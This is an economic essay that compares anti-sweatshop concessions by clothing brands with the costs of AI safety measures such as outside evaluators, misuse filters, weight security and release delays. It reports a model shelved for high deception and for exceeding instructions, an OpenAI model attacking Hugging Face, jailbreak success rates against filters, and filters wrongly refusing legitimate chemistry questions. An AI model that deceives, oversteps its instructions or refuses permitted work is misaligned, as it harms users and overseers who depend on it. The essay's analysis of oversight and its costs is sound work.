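The final version of *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), published in the *American Economic Review*, is less positive about the campaigns than the 2005 version, which called them "win-win". *No Sweat?* (Mahmood and Powell, 2024), a review by two critics of the campaigns, gives the range of the 2010 paper's estimates for jobs lost to the minimum wage.

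| Outcome | 2004 version | 2005 version | 2010 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra real wage gain at targeted plants | 9% to 25% | 20% to 25% | Large |
| Effect of campaigns on jobs | None significant | None significant | None significant |
| Jobs lost to the minimum wage | Up to 10% | About 10% | 12% to 36% |
| Closures | More likely at large exporters | No estimate | More likely at smaller plants |
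| Investment and profits | No estimate | No estimate | Both fell |

All three versions find that campaigns did not reduce employment, but this finding excludes the effects of the minimum wage. Blattman (2010), in *Do anti-sweatshop campaigns reduce employment?*, reported that the final paper found no reduction, and a reader objected that the paper's last page described job losses across manufacturing. Both were right, because the losses came from the minimum wage. Mahmood and Powell point out that activists had also demanded a higher minimum wage, so a full account of activism's effects would include some of those losses.

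The finding about the campaigns themselves is also open to doubt. Between 1990 and 1996, the average exporting plant in the targeted industries grew from 404 production workers to 766, while other exporters shrank from 400 to 297. But foreign demand for shoes and clothing was growing quickly, and a plant can nearly double its workforce and still employ fewer people than it would have without the campaign. Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti-sweatshop activism on employment*, reanalyzed the same data using synthetic control, which compares the targeted firms with a weighted mix of others whose employment had followed the same path before the campaigns. On this comparison, the campaigns reduced employment at the targeted firms by 29.8%. Makioka's comparison group is probably better, since the original group plainly had different prospects.

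The estimates of closures are harder to interpret. In the 2004 version, about 10% of all plants closed each year, and clothing and shoe exporters with more than 100 workers were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to close. But Harrison and Scorse found no sign that closures were concentrated among the plants that had raised wages most. Some plants may have moved to cheaper countries, and fewer new ones opened in these industries as the decade went on. In the 2010 version, the extra risk was instead among smaller plants, where one would expect a wage increase to do the most damage.

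Profits fell at the factories, but not necessarily at Nike. According to the 2005 version, Nike's share of the world footwear market rose by almost half during the 1990s, while the company was paying for higher wages and an expensive public relations effort.

### A small share of the price

Wages are a small part of what a shopper pays. Harrison and Scorse cite a 1998 statement by Nike that labour in developing countries made up about 4% of the price of a $90 shoe, or $3.60. *Global Apparel Production and Sweatshop Labor* measured labour's share of clothing production costs in the United States and Mexico. It concluded that small increases in retail prices, within the range American consumers told pollsters they would accept, would pay for substantial raises. Such polls are weak evidence of how people actually shop.

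If wages are 3% of the price of a $20 T-shirt, a 50% raise would add 30 cents, or 1.5% of the price. The same calculation gave 0.1% of sales for McDonald's eggs and 3.8% for a chicken specialist.

The retail price makes the burden look lighter than it is, however, because neither the brand nor the factory receives all of it. A 50% raise on Nike's $3.60 of labour costs $1.80 a pair. In an example with invented prices and margins, Nike sells the pair to a shop for $45 and keeps 10% as profit, so the raise would take 40% of that profit. If the contractor sells the pair to Nike for $18 and keeps 5%, the raise would cost twice its 90-cent profit. A campaigner can truthfully call the raise trivial because it is 2% of what the shopper pays, even though it would be ruinous for the contractor. Unless the brand pays more per pair, the contractor has to cut jobs, break its promise or close.

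Brands can also avoid the cost by never opening a factory. A newspaper column that Mankiw (2006) reprinted in *In Praise of Sweatshops* imagines a manager who proposes making clothes in a very poor country for 25 cents an hour, and a boss who refuses because students would boycott the company on every campus. According to the column, brands therefore prefer countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, where machines do more of the work. Data on Indonesian plants cannot test this claim, because the workers who would lose live in countries where the factories were never built.

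### What contractors did with the bill

Contractors sometimes tried to avoid even very small wage increases. Common Dreams (2013) reported that after mass strikes in Indonesia won a higher minimum wage, at least six factories working for Nike applied for an exemption that would let them pay $3.70 a day instead of $4. Based on Nike's 1998 figure, a raise of that size would add about 30 cents to a $90 pair of shoes. Factories had to show two years without a profit to get the exemption, so some may have been unable to pay the new minimum. At least one, in Sukabumi, withdrew its application.

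When a contractor fails, its workers bear the loss. The PT Kizone factory, which produced for Nike and Adidas, closed in 2011 and left 2,700 people without jobs, as Kumar describes in *The Rise and Fall of Adidas*. Indonesian law entitled them to severance pay, and when it went unpaid, campaigners started a new campaign against Adidas. They had to target the brand because the company that legally owed the money had gone.

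### The Bangladesh accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Brands had relied on voluntary inspections for years, with poor results. Kuttner (2013) describes a factory in Pakistan that burned a month after inspectors approved it, killing about 300 workers trapped behind locked doors. Within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, unions and mostly European brands signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

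Signatories paid a yearly fee based on how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to a maximum of $500,000. For a brand that bought 50 million garments a year, the maximum fee was one cent per garment. The repairs cost far more. The Worker Rights Consortium, a monitoring group that campaigned for the accord, estimated in 2013 that making the country's factories safe would cost about $3 billion over five years. That is about 9 cents for each of the roughly seven billion garments exported a year, or less than half of 1% of the price of a $20 shirt.

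The accord required brands to agree commercial terms that made repairs affordable for their suppliers, but it did not specify how much brands had to contribute. Benjamin Powell, the co-author of *No Sweat?*, writes for the Independent Institute that multinational companies paid for the monitoring while Bangladeshi firms had to finance the improvements. On the figures above, the brand's certain cost was about a cent a shirt and the factory's was about 9 cents, which the factory had to pay before it could sell the garments. A small firm without savings or a bank loan could lose all its orders because it could not pay for a repair, even if the average cost per shirt across the country was low.

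Cost alone does not explain which companies signed the accord. *After Horror, Apologetics*, published by Dollars & Sense, reports that only two American retailers signed, while most chose an alternative that was not legally binding. Companies paid for monitoring under both schemes, so the more important difference was probably that the accord could be enforced against them. A retailer can budget for inspections but cannot easily cap what a court might order. A binding promise can therefore be harder to win than a voluntary one, even when both cost a cent per shirt.

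The effects on workers were mixed. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, used a synthetic control to estimate that there were 33.3% fewer factories in 2016, and that employment was 28.3% lower in 2017, than if there had been no reaction to the disaster. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, applied the same method to labour force surveys and found that working conditions improved. They also found that women's wages rose at first but by 2016 were about 20% lower than they would otherwise have been, and that workers had become less likely to have written contracts.

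Neither study separates the accord's effect from those of other changes. Bangladesh also raised its minimum wage, buyers became reluctant to use small subcontractors, and some companies may have left because being associated with the country had become embarrassing. Still, the direction of the results fits a reform that brands imposed and factories paid for. It also fits a study of Costa Rica that Mahmood and Powell summarise, in which suppliers cut jobs substantially after multinational buyers imposed labour standards.

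How much a worker loses when a job disappears depends on what else is available. Mahmood and Powell collected press reports of sweatshop wages and calculated that those in Bangladesh averaged $5.81 a day, adjusted for local prices, while more than half the population lived on less than $3.65. They assumed a 60-hour week and a worker with nobody else to support, which makes factory pay look better. The job losses came with a safety benefit that wage data don't measure. Powell acknowledges that Bangladesh has had no disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza since the agreements began.

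### Whether the brands kept paying

Brands renewed the accord with successor agreements in 2018 and 2021. The 2013 agreement had also committed them to keep up orders from their main suppliers for at least two years, where commercially viable, but that commitment ran out well before the pandemic. When shops closed in the spring of 2020, most large brands cancelled orders or delayed payment, and they refused to pay for more than $16 billion of orders, according to *Unraveling Global Threads* (2025). C&A, Next, ASOS and New Look were among the companies that initially cancelled some or all of their orders. Nearly one million workers in Bangladesh lost their jobs or were sent home, and factories that had borrowed to install fire doors still had to repay their loans.

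Brands can also lower the cost of a promise by moving production. ProPublica found that Nike's supply chain in Indonesia had grown in places where the minimum wage is below one leading estimate of a living wage and shrunk in areas that pay better. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nike accused of shifting production to regions with lower minimum wage*, Nike's suppliers have since 2015 cut around 36,000 jobs in areas where the minimum is typically about $300 a month, and added nearly 112,000 in parts of Central and West Java where it is about $165.

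A supplier that moves from a better-paid area to a less-developed region can pay workers 45% less and still obey the law in both places. Nike argued that less-developed regions should not be excluded from economic growth, and those regions gained about three jobs for each one the better-paid areas lost.

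## The cost of testing, safeguards and security at AI companies

Clothing brands could leave the contractors that ran their factories to pay for fire doors. AI developers have no such contractors, so they pay for most safety work themselves, although charities cover part of the cost of outside evaluators. Developers publish few figures on this spending, but they do publish some measurements, mostly of computing, and the terms of their agreements with evaluators, which are enough for rough estimates.

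### A yardstick from Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share listing in October 2026. OpenAI has not yet listed, so Anthropic's accounts are the better source. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but the loss is a poor measure of the business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's rising share price forced it to revalue notes it had issued, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that revenue now exceeds the cost of computing.

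The estimates below treat $16.3 billion as Anthropic's revenue for a year. The company's sales have grown quickly, so this probably makes safety measures look more expensive than they are. Where a cost depends on computing, the estimates use invented percentages, assuming that computing takes 80% of revenue and that half of that spending goes on serving customers.

McDonald's cage-free pledge cost about 0.1% of its sales. The same share of Anthropic's revenue is $16 million a year. A chicken specialist might pay 3.8% of its sales for slower-growing birds, which would be about $620 million a year at Anthropic's revenue.

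### Testing before release

Before releasing a model, a developer checks whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it deceives its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outsiders take part. Some groups run their own tests on early versions of a model, others review OpenAI's methods, and individual experts try the model on tasks from their own field and judge how much it would help a novice.

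OpenAI offers all these assessors payment or free use of its models, and some decline. It gives no total cost. Anthropic has published one useful figure on labour, an estimated 3,000 hours that testers spent attacking the first version of its misuse filters. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $600,000, or 0.004% of revenue.

Other tests need more computing than labour. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained the model further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it that way. It asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks, since few groups outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat the training. Testing agents, which combine a model with software that lets it act, is also expensive. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, said so in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives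 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Governments do some of the testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested its o3 model, as had the independent testing groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

Testing would cost more if developers did it the way evaluators want. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is not enough, because a model can do harm inside the company long before then, and the risk depends heavily on how well the company monitors it. The paper adds that a final test could not have caught the incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

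Testing a model throughout training takes more people than one final round of tests, but evaluators who work alongside the developer don't necessarily delay the release. If a developer mainly wants to avoid delay, the more thorough testing could be easier to concede, unless the evaluators find something serious.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The six have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

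METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

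In October, METR finished an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, and that Anthropic let METR use its models for free. The work comes to about half a person-year, which would cost METR about $265,000 if each person costs $500,000 a year. Anthropic's own outlay was mostly employees' time.

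If hosting six evaluators costs Anthropic $1 million each per year, including the time of the staff who answer their questions, the $6 million total would be 0.04% of its revenue. That is a little over a third of the share of sales that McDonald's spends on eggs. The number of evaluators is reported, but the $1 million is a guess. The true figure would have to be almost three times as high for evaluators to cost as large a share of revenue as eggs do at McDonald's.

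Disclosing what the evaluators learn could cost Anthropic far more than providing their desks and laptops. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive, including details of computing and training, or could help malicious actors. Press reports before the listing expected a valuation above $2 trillion. If an unredacted report helped rivals enough to lower that valuation by 0.1%, Anthropic would lose $2 billion in value, more than 300 times the assumed cost of hosting the evaluators.

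The right to redact limits how much a company can lose this way by giving evaluators access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. For this assessment Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in its October announcement.

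The cap disadvantages the public, because readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Although METR is financially independent of Anthropic, it still relies on the company for access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give evaluators employee-level access too. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

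| Assessor | People and time | What it examines | Main limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
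| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the systems that monitor its models | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Goodfire | Embedded researchers | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish a list of the requests OpenAI refuses and give its complete findings to the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

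NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI seems to be retreating from the pledge. The terms are still better than those of a year earlier. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the group can now tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work.

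Staff costs cannot explain why OpenAI stopped short. Apollo Research's team amounts to two person-years, or about $1 million at the rate assumed for METR, and giving evaluators the same access to internal files as an employee costs hardly anything extra. OpenAI was more likely protecting its secrets or worried about what the assessors would find. A campaigner who asks for "outside evaluation" is therefore asking for a very small concession or quite a large one, depending on how much the evaluators may see and publish.

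### Safety frameworks, model reports and the law

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A model report, often called a system card, gives the results for one model. Much of the expense is in the tests, which the developer may already be running. The rest is writing, legal review and the time senior people spend agreeing on the wording. Fifty people working on this for two months, a generous guess at the staffing, would amount to just over eight person-years, or about $4 million at $500,000 per person-year. That would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue each time it releases a major model.

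When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that bringing an average high-risk system, priced at around €170,000, into line with the rules would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the price, comparable to the chicken specialist's burden. A supporting study estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

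The Commission made these forecasts for products such as software that screens job applicants, before lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. They still show how the burden depends on size. If Anthropic had to pay for the most expensive quality management system in that range, the first-year bill would be about 0.003% of its revenue, while a small supplier with one product could lose its whole margin.

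California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The full set of duties applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold and 0.006% for Anthropic. The cap limits one cost of breaking the law and doesn't measure the cost of complying. New York adopted a similar law soon afterwards, but a company can reuse most of the framework it wrote for California.

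### Filters against misuse

Filters are the safeguard with the best cost data. Anthropic's filters, called constitutional classifiers, are smaller models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. They stop an exchange if it seems likely to help someone build, for instance, a chemical weapon. Running them alongside the main model adds to the company's expenses, and they make the model less useful because they sometimes block legitimate questions, such as a chemistry student's.

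Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters meant to stop users from tricking a model into giving harmful answers. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The paper reports that an improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to trick the model, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

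A year later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported refusals of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, and Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1%. Most of the saving came from changing which requests receive a thorough check. A very cheap detector first looks at the main model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The extra computing is then

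overhead = a + φb

where a is the cost of the cheap detector, b is the cost of the larger classifier, and φ is the share of traffic it has to read. With invented numbers, if the detector adds 0.2%, the larger classifier would add 20%, and 4% of traffic reaches it, the overhead is 0.2% + 0.8% = 1%. Checking everything with the larger classifier would cost 20 times as much.

If serving customers takes 40% of revenue, an overhead of 23.7% costs 9.5% of revenue and an overhead of 1% costs 0.4%. In one year, the burden fell from more than the chicken specialist's worst case to about four times McDonald's burden from cage-free eggs. Economists' estimates of the extra cost of cage-free eggs, made a decade apart, show no similar fall, because a hen without a cage still needs more floor space.

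Anthropic measured the overhead and refusal rates on its own products, and it has an interest in showing that they are low. The refusal rate is also an average over all traffic. Most customers never ask about pathogens, so the wrongly blocked requests come mainly from biologists and chemists, who could find the product much less useful. The filters also cover a narrow set of topics. Broader filters would block more legitimate work, particularly in computer security, where attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

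### Security for model weights

A model's weights are the files that hold what it learned in training. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it and can strip out its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research institute RAND, listed 38 ways to steal them and set out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states. RAND did not think any developer could yet reach that level.

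Anthropic introduced stricter protection in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights. It also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, which slows theft because the weights are large. At a limit of one megabyte a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days, during which the company could notice.

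Such controls require paying engineers, and they slow down researchers who need to move large files for ordinary reasons. Anthropic has not published the total cost. A security team of 33 people at $500,000 each would cost Anthropic the same share of its revenue as eggs cost McDonald's, but a company defending itself against foreign intelligence services surely needs a larger team. Matching the lower estimate for the chicken specialist would take about 1,240 people. Anthropic's true figure probably lies somewhere in this wide range.

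Companies would spend much of this money on security without any campaign, because the model weights are their most valuable property. Only the cost of protection beyond what a company would choose anyway counts as a concession to a safety campaign. An example is protection against a government that wants the model for weapons and would not compete for customers.

### Computing reserved for safety research

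In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing later increased tenfold, the reserved share would fall to 2% of the total.

Even so, OpenAI seems not to have kept the pledge. In May 2024 it disbanded the team that was to use the computing. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more. These accounts come from insiders, some of them unhappy, and OpenAI has not released usage records that could confirm or refute them.

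No outsider has checked Anthropic's allocation either. METR planned to examine how the company divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Cage-free pledges are easier to check because the Department of Agriculture counts hens. Checking a promise of computing requires measuring how the company uses it and agreeing on what counts as safety research, since work that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product.

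A pledge of 20% of current computing would cost much more than the other measures. Assuming Anthropic spends 80% of its revenue on computing, the pledge would cost it 16% of revenue, or $2.6 billion a year. The cost is bounded because it is easy to calculate, but it is at least twice the chicken specialist's burden.

### How the costs compare

| Measure | Estimated cost as a share of sales | Basis |
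|---|---|---|
| Attack-testing a filter for 3,000 hours | 0.004% | Developer's estimate of hours, assumed pay |
| Hosting six outside evaluators for a year | 0.04% | Reported headcount, guessed cost per person |
| Writing a framework and reports for one major model | 0.03% | Guess |
| Filters, 2026 version | 0.4% | Developer's measurement, assumed share of computing |
| Filters, 2025 version | 9.5% | Developer's measurement, assumed share of computing |
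| Security for weights | Perhaps 0.1% to 3.8% | Guess |
| A fifth of current computing for safety research | 16% | Hypothetical pledge, assumed share of computing |
| *McDonald's, cage-free eggs* | *0.1%* | *Farm cost study* |
| *A 50% raise for the makers of a $20 T-shirt* | *1.5%* | *Assumed labour share* |
| *Chicken specialist, slower-growing birds* | *3.8% to 7.5%* | *Cost studies, invented company* |

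Most of the AI measures cost less than the garment figure, and the paperwork and evaluators cost less than the egg figure. A price rise could also cover some of the measures. For example, a business that pays Anthropic $1,000 a month would hardly notice an extra $4 for the newer filters.

Comparing costs as shares of revenue leaves out the value of the other uses a developer has for its chips. For a restaurant chain, the cost of cage-free eggs is the premium it pays on each one. A developer short of chips has to take computing for filters or safety research away from training its next model or serving customers. It then loses the profit or progress those chips would have brought, which may be worth much more than it paid for them. Anthropic has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks it will need more. The estimates for computing-heavy measures are therefore more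 likely too low than too high.

### Measures that help sell the product

Some of this work brings in money. Companies are more willing to offer a model to their own customers if it has filters and a published record of tests, and buyers in banking or medicine will ask how the developer protects their data. The clearest case is OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, which is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks the agreement looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

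Anthropic treats safety partly as a selling point to investors. Its October presentation to them devoted a lot of space to safety measures, according to IT之家. But in Mowshowitz's reading, its prospectus downplays the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also infers that Anthropic will host evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. One would expect roughly this from a company that compared the costs in the table with what it would lose by falling behind a rival.

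Filters against biological weapons have much less commercial appeal, because they inconvenience customers and mostly protect other people. The same is true of defending weights against a foreign army, and of an evaluator's report that finds a serious fault. For these measures, the developer bears nearly the full cost shown in the table, minus any gain in reputation.

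## The cost of delayed releases, withheld capabilities and pauses

Unlike spending on evaluators, filters and security staff, the cost of a delay does not appear in a developer's accounts, because it consists of profit the company never earned and customers who went to a rival that did not wait. Johnston worried most about losing customers to a rival, since he could see no limit to what a developer might lose that way. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both losses.

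### An estimate of the loss

Suppose a developer has a finished model that would add g to its monthly profit, on top of what it earns from the models it already sells. It holds the model back for d months. By the time it releases the model, rivals have taken a share s of that extra profit, and they keep it for T months. Then

loss = g(d + sT)

Here gd is the profit the model would have earned while the company held it back, and gsT is the profit lost from customers who move to a rival. With illustrative inputs of g = $500 million, d = 3, s = 0.1 and T = 24, the loss is $500 million × (3 + 2.4), or $2.7 billion. If every rival waits as long, nobody gains customers from the delay, so s is zero and the loss falls to $1.5 billion.

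Anthropic's sales give some idea of whether $500 million a month is realistic. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, or about $1.7 billion more per month. A new model that brought in all of that growth would add $500 million to monthly profit if the company kept 29 cents of each extra dollar. The adjusted operating margin was only 11%, but that is after subtracting research and other costs that do not rise with each new customer. A minor update would add much less than $500 million.

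At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic sells about $67 billion a year. (The estimates above assumed $16.3 billion a year, so fixed costs such as hosting evaluators are about a quarter of the share of sales given there.) A loss of $2.7 billion is 4% of annual sales and a little over a third of a year's operating profit. The chicken specialist would bear almost the same burden, 3.8% of sales and more than a third of profit, but every year rather than once for each delay.

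The formula assumes that the developer's later models still arrive on schedule, which is reasonable if researchers keep working during the delay. If training stops as well, every later model is delayed too. If each of the next four models would add another $500 million a month and each comes out three months late, even a matched delay would cost $6 billion.

### What a rival can do in three months

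The value of s depends on how far rivals get while the developer waits. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or 1.78, in three months. If a developer held back a model with a 27-hour horizon for three months, a rival that started level with it would reach 48 hours.

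The growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the three-month growth factor stays between about 1.7 and 1.9. The horizons themselves are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

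Customers may not notice a gap of that size. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, extrapolated from METR's data, are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a three-month lag loses fewer customers than METR's trend implies, because customers pay for real work.

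Prices also fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. It falls fastest, by 66% a quarter, when a level of performance is new. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a short time before competitors catch up. If a developer had a model that could do a job for $10 in January but held it back until April, and a rival reached the same level in January, the going price would be around $3.40 by April. If no rival had matched the model, the developer could still charge the premium in April.

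A developer four months ahead of its rivals could delay a release by three months and lose few customers, but a developer level with its rivals would miss the most profitable months if it waited that long. Safety campaigners who want a delay are therefore asking less of the leader than of a company in a close race, though the leader may not believe its lead is safe.

### Two delays in the autumn of 2026

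On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do, without checking back for directions.

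OpenAI still had new products after the cancellation. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two further models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so the gap was at most two months. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra would have added $500 million a month, OpenAI lost no more than $1 billion in direct profit. The true loss was probably much lower, because the model would have replaced one that was a few weeks old. OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders cannot check whether customers left in the meantime.

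Releasing the model would also have been expensive. According to Gangwar, GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to improve most on its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. Businesses would have given it access to their files and accounts, where a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions does the most damage. If b is what the developer expects to lose by releasing an unsafe model, through lawsuits, departing customers and new regulation, the net cost of holding it back is g(d + sT) − b. That net cost could well have been negative for GPT-6.1 Astra. When campaigners have evidence of a fault, the delay they seek can therefore cost the developer less than g(d + sT), though a developer that finds the fault itself may not need a campaign.

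Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week wait before the next release so that researchers can build protections against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in general releases. By contrast, Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company is delaying training by at least six weeks.

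The cost depends on what is delayed. If only the general release waits, Anthropic's researchers can still use the model to help build the next one. If training waits, later models are delayed too. If only the release waits and the share of profit lost to rivals, s, grows in proportion to the delay, then an s of 0.1 for three months implies 0.046 for six weeks. With the other inputs unchanged, the loss from a six-week delay is about $1.2 billion, or 1.8% of annual sales.

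*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The estimated loss of $1.2 billion is 0.06% of a $2 trillion valuation, too small to distinguish from normal daily trading. Investors may also have welcomed a lower risk of another hacking incident, or concluded from the pause that the model must be good.

### Holding back part of a model

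A developer can also release a model on time but block some of its capabilities. If the blocked capability accounts for a share w of the model's extra profit, and the block lasts T months, the developer loses wgT. If the biology questions that the filters block make up 2% of the profit, blocking them for two years costs $240 million. Computer security might account for 15%, and blocking it for two years would cost $1.8 billion, more than a matched three-month delay of the whole model. A narrow restriction can therefore cost more than a delay if it covers a popular use and lasts long enough.

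Exempting trusted users from a restriction reduces the loss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, provides for filters against chemical and biological weapons with such exemptions. If trusted users accounted for three-quarters of the lost sales, the cost in the biology example would fall from $240 million to $60 million, plus the expense of vetting them. Drug companies and universities are easy to identify, so this restriction is probably one of the cheaper ones to grant.

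The cost of delaying a release depends heavily on the commercial setting. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version until November because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. The delay cost the company almost nothing, since it had no product to sell.

Anthropic's first version of Claude is a more informative case. Anthropic had trained it by the summer of 2022 but held it back, later explaining that it had not wanted to speed up the race between developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it became the best-known chatbot in the world. Claude did not reach the public until March 2023, so Anthropic gave up roughly half a year while the market was forming, a very bad time for a delay. It still earned $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, which shows that a delay at a bad time need not ruin a developer.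 This one case does not show that waiting is safe, because a developer that had waited and failed would be much less well known. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned by going first.

### How companies have reworded their pause conditions

The cost of triggering a pause condition depends on how long the pause lasts (d in the formula), which has no upper limit and which the developer cannot know in advance. Developers have dealt with this open-ended cost by rewriting the conditions.

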